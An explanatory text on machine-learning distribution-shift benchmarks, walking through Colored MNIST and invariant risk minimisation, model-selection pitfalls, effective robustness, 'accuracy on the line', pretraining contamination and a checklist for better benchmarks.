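Researchers still use DomainBed. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), for example, reports gains of 2 to 4 points on PACS, VLCS and Office-Home. It freezes the pretrained network so that differences come from the training objective and not from how well each method tunes the features. But freezing the network also lowers the ERM baseline on PACS to 62.2%, compared with 85.7% in the original study. It is not known whether the gains would hold under full training.

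### Colored MNIST, step by step

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues designed Colored MNIST in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) to expose one failure, which is relying on a *spurious correlation*, a link between a feature and the label that later changes. The task has two labels instead of ten.

1. Give the digits 0–4 the label 0 and the digits 5–9 the label 1.
2. Flip the label with probability 25%. The result is the final label.
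3. Choose a colour that matches the final label, red for 1 and green for 0. Then swap the colour with probability 20% in the first training domain, 10% in the second, and 90% in the test domain.

A classifier that uses only shape can be right only 75% of the time in every domain, because of the flipped labels. One that uses only colour is right 80% and 90% of the time in the two training domains, but 10% in the test domain. Combining the two doesn't improve training accuracy, because colour is more reliable whenever they disagree.

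The task violates the covariate shift assumption, because the same image has different label probabilities in different domains. A red 3 has label 1 with probability 57% in the first training domain, 75% in the second and 4% in the test domain. There is almost no label shift, since each label applies to about half the images in every domain.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The first two rows are calculated and the rest are averages over ten runs.

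| Classifier | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 85 | 10 |
| Shape only, at its best | 75 | 75 |
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 |

*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) is the method that Arjovsky and colleagues propose. With $R^e$ for the loss in training domain $e$ and $\Phi$ for the network's output score, it looks for a solution to

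$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2 \right]$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero if multiplying all the scores by some number $w$ slightly above or below 1 would not reduce the loss in any domain. For a colour classifier, the ideal score for a red image is $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$ in the first domain and $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.20$ in the second, so no single score suits both. For a shape classifier, the ideal score is $\ln(0.75/0.25) \approx 1.10$ in both, and the penalty vanishes.

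Unlabelled test images would not necessarily solve the problem. About half the images are red in every domain, so an encoder that keeps only the colour produces perfectly matched features. So does an encoder that keeps only the shape. The domain classifier in gradient reversal can't tell the domains apart with either encoder, and the loss on source labels favours colour. Kim and colleagues ran existing adaptation methods on Colored MNIST and two sets of photographs with spurious correlations, using few target images. Most helped little, and some did worse than ERM. Their own method beat ERM by 6.6 points on Colored MNIST and by 38.9 and 49.5 points on the two sets of photographs.

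IRM's success also depends on how its settings are chosen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four inventors of IRM, found that all nine methods score between 10.0% and 10.5% on the reversed domain when they choose models by accuracy on held-back training images. This is expected from the numbers above, because that rule prefers a colour classifier with 85% accuracy to a shape classifier with 75%. With oracle validation, IRM reaches 65.2% and ERM reaches 30.0%.

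*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found the same pattern. It offers this as a possible reason why methods reported to work on Colored MNIST failed on its hospital data, where it did not use test labels for model selection.

Holding out a whole training domain fails here for a different reason. If the hidden domain has 10% of its colours swapped, the two training domains have 20% and 90% swapped. A network that learns the colours in one of these misclassifies most images in the other, so a network that has learned nothing scores higher, at 50%. The rule probably picks settings under which the network barely learns, since ERM's accuracy on this hidden domain falls from 72.7% to 46.0%.

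Training set size also matters. In the version of Colored MNIST used in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), ERM's accuracy under shift rises from 69% with 500 training images to 90% with 2,000, and IRM's lead over ERM shrinks from 3 points to 1. The paper argues that methods like IRM suit simple features whose link to the label shifts strongly, such as colour, and that the subtler shifts in most of DomainBed can break the conditions these methods need. A good score on Colored MNIST is therefore evidence about only one kind of failure, under favourable conditions.

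### Does robustness to artificial changes carry over?

Colored MNIST, Rotated MNIST and MNIST-M are *synthetic* shifts, because researchers made them by altering existing images. MNIST to USPS is closer to a *natural* shift, in which different people collected the two datasets, though resizing the images adds a synthetic element.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, examined whether robustness to synthetic shifts predicts robustness to natural ones. They tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions, including noise, blur, simulated fog, adversarial attacks (tiny changes computed to cause misclassification) and several newly collected sets of photographs.

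A more accurate model usually does better on shifted images too, so they first remove that effect. Let $\text{acc}_1$ be a model's accuracy on the standard test set, $\text{acc}_2$ its accuracy under shift, and $\beta(x)$ the shifted accuracy that ordinary models with standard accuracy $x$ typically reach. The *effective robustness* of a model $f$ is

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

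Suppose model A falls from 80% to 75% accuracy under shift, and model B from 90% to 76%. If ordinary models that start at 80% typically fall to 70%, and those that start at 90% typically fall to 82%, then A's effective robustness, its shifted accuracy minus the typical value, is +5 points, and B's is −6. B is still more accurate on the shifted images, but only because it was more accurate before the shift.

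Taori and colleagues measured how effective robustness on synthetic shifts correlates with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, which carefully recreates the ImageNet test set with new photographs. The correlation was 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks, so neither is a very useful substitute for testing on new photographs.

Adversarial training helped with small changes between neighbouring video frames, giving an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one dataset. But it lowered general accuracy so much that the models scored 8.5 points worse on the shifted frames than the same networks trained without it. A benchmark that reported only effective robustness would make the adversarially trained models look like the better choice.

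Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and some large datasets did not help. On ImageNetV2, extra data at best reduced the drop in accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

These results apply to averages over many corruptions. Taori and colleagues found that some individual corruptions, such as blur and brightness, predict natural robustness better, although training on them did not make models much more robust. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) presents a method for selecting corruptions that predict natural robustness better than existing synthetic benchmarks. Synthetic tests might become better proxies, but researchers have to check them against natural shifts first.

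The same problem affects methods that estimate accuracy on a new domain without labels. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested ten of them on 29 shifted datasets and found that they work on synthetic corruptions, which earlier papers had mostly used to test them, but perform poorly on natural shifts.

### When the best ordinary model also wins under shift

*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that for many models and pairs of datasets, accuracy under shift rises along a precise line as accuracy on the original distribution rises. Theory does not require this, since bounds like the one by Ben-David and colleagues allow two models with equal source accuracy to differ widely on a target distribution far from the source. One exception to the pattern is wildlife camera pictures, where models pretrained on ImageNet follow a different line from models trained from scratch.

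If the line held everywhere, researchers could ignore distribution shift and just build better classifiers. MNIST to USPS is a weak counterexample. The source-only models of Choi and colleagues and of Volpi and colleagues were almost equally accurate on MNIST but 37 points apart on USPS. However, the two groups prepared their images differently, which may explain much of the gap.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that accuracy on the line often comes from the choice of test data. They call a benchmark *misspecified* for testing robustness to spurious correlations if a model that uses those correlations still does well on the shifted data. According to an earlier abstract, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, for a dataset to avoid this, the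 spurious correlation has to reverse or become much less informative in the test domain.

The shift must be large enough that a classifier relying on the spurious feature scores below one relying on the stable feature. In Colored MNIST, if the test domain swaps a share $p$ of the colours, a colour classifier scores $1-p$ and a shape classifier scores 75%, so the test exposes reliance on colour only if $p$ is above 25%. At $p = 20\%$, colour predicts the label less reliably than in training (80% against an average of 85%), but the colour classifier still scores 5 points higher than the shape classifier. A researcher who used that test domain would see test accuracy rise with training-domain accuracy, a pattern called "accuracy on the line", and conclude that spurious correlations do no harm.

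Salaudeen and colleagues prove that accuracy on the line disappears when a benchmark meets their conditions. They then checked leading datasets, which came from DomainBed and WILDS according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), and most still showed accuracy on the line. This could explain why ERM is so hard to beat on DomainBed, since methods that avoid shortcuts gain no advantage on a test where shortcuts don't lower the score.

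A strong linear relationship between models' accuracy on the source and target data suggests that a dataset can't test for spurious correlations, but the lack of one doesn't prove that it can. The scatter in the MNIST to USPS results, for example, may come only from different margins around the digits.

Averaging can also create the linear trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. Suppose a better model raises accuracy from 70% to 80% on 800 ordinary test images, but lowers it from 60% to 40% on 200 images where a shortcut fails. Overall accuracy still rises from 68% to 72%. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched common benchmarks for such groups and found coherent ones where the trend does not hold. Such a search will find some groups by chance, so it matters that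 the images in a group have something recognisable in common.

A benchmark with accuracy on the line may be realistic for applications where shortcuts keep working, such as classifying holiday photographs, but not for all applications. Stanford HAI describes a model that learned to recognise collapsed lungs from X-rays that often showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. Such a model would miss the untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most, yet it would score highly on a test set full of chest tubes.

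### Has the model already seen the target?

Domain generalisation assumes that the test domain is new to the model. That assumption is doubtful for a model pretrained on billions of images from the web. MNIST and USPS have been public for decades, so many web-scraped training sets probably contain copies of both.

Pretraining on target images changes what a test measures. If those images had no labels, the model has already trained on roughly what unsupervised adaptation allows. If they came with captions that name the object, it has also trained on target labels.

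*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) finds that even supervised pretraining on ImageNet leaks information about test domains that resemble ImageNet, but not about domains that look very different. Training from scratch would be the cleanest test, but PACS and VLCS are too small, and few people train from scratch in practice. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) ask whether recent gains on these benchmarks come from better methods or just stronger pretraining.

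Researchers have tried two remedies for image models. One is to control the training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* extracts one large set of natural images and one of renditions, such as drawings, from the web collection LAION, so that a model can train on one style and first encounter the other in the test. The other remedy is to test on many targets of varying unfamiliarity. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) does this for CLIP with 33 datasets and concludes that genuinely unseen data call for different fine-tuning methods. It also warns that forcing a pretrained model to ignore all differences between domains can make it forget useful features.

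Language models have the same problem with test questions. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) added copies of a mathematics test to pretraining data. Scores rose, but results on modified questions showed that the models had memorised answers instead of learning to solve the problems.

Common defences against contamination are to keep a private test set and to replace questions regularly, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes. However, a private set written in the same style as the public one could still give an inflated score. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) fine-tuned models on material related to some of a benchmark's questions and tested them on the others. After ten epochs, Qwen3-8B scored 68.9% on questions it had not trained on, compared with 59.0% after clean training.

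### A checklist

The evidence supports these requirements for a benchmark of distribution shift:

1. Keep separate tables for adaptation and generalisation, and state which target images each method used.
2. Include several kinds of shift, at least one of them natural and at least one that reverses a spurious correlation. *NICO++* (2023) measures how much the images and the labelling rule change in nine datasets, which helps to show whether a collection covers more than one kind. Its makers want the labelling rule to change as little as possible, whereas a test for shortcuts needs the link between some feature and the label to change.
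3. Vary the class proportions, and remove some classes from the target. Gradient reversal lost most of its gain on USPS when some digits became scarce in MNIST.
4. Supply a labelled validation domain that is separate from the test domain. It must contain the same sort of danger, because a validation set in which colour still predicts the label selects colour classifiers.
5. Give the unadapted model the same backbone, augmentation and number of settings to try as every other method.
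6. Report the worst domain next to the average. ERM's 52.0% on Colored MNIST is the average of 72.7%, 73.2% and 10.0%. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) found that the worst and median scores on this task came close together after a reversed domain joined the dataset, but stayed far apart after the addition of another ordinary one.
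7. State the uncertainty from the whole procedure. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated their entire study three times, with new data splits and a new search for settings each time. For gradient reversal on Colored MNIST, with whole domains held back for validation, the standard error was 7.7 points.
8. Record the pretraining data, and keep some target images private.

A benchmark should not add difficulty by collecting images that current models get wrong, because such a set is hard mainly for the model used to select it. ImageNet-A, for example, contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models just slightly better than that network improved very quickly on it, by at least 8 points for every point gained on ImageNet.

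### Objections

The first difficulty is computing time. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks for DomainBed. Even a modest digit benchmark with ten methods, three shifts, three sets of class proportions, 20 settings and five seeds needs 9,000 training runs. At five minutes each, that is 750 hours on one graphics card. A group with less computing power could drop some methods or settings, as long as it treats the baseline the same way. Dropping shifts or seeds would save as much time but make the results hard to interpret.

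Natural shifts also have unclear causes. If a classifier fails on USPS, the reason could be the stroke width, the framing, the class proportions or damaged digits. A failure on Colored MNIST has only one possible cause, because the designers changed only one thing. This is a good reason to use both kinds, with synthetic shifts to find out why a method fails and natural ones to find out whether the failure matters. Few natural shifts are available for testing, and Taori and colleagues point out that solving all of theirs would still leave others.

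Some standard tasks are unrealistic. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would simply label a few, and they suggest testing on medical images from different hospitals or driving in different cities instead.

Finally, no single score fits every use. A user who is sure that the link between colour and label in Colored MNIST will hold should prefer the colour classifier, even though it fails where the link reverses. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) found the same trade-off in large models. It fine-tuned two vision-language models on examples where a spurious correlation leads them to wrong answers. Including more kinds of spurious correlation in the training set improved the models' results on new kinds but worsened their results on ordinary images. Whether this fine-tuning is worthwhile depends on how often misleading images will turn up, which a benchmark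 can't specify for every user.
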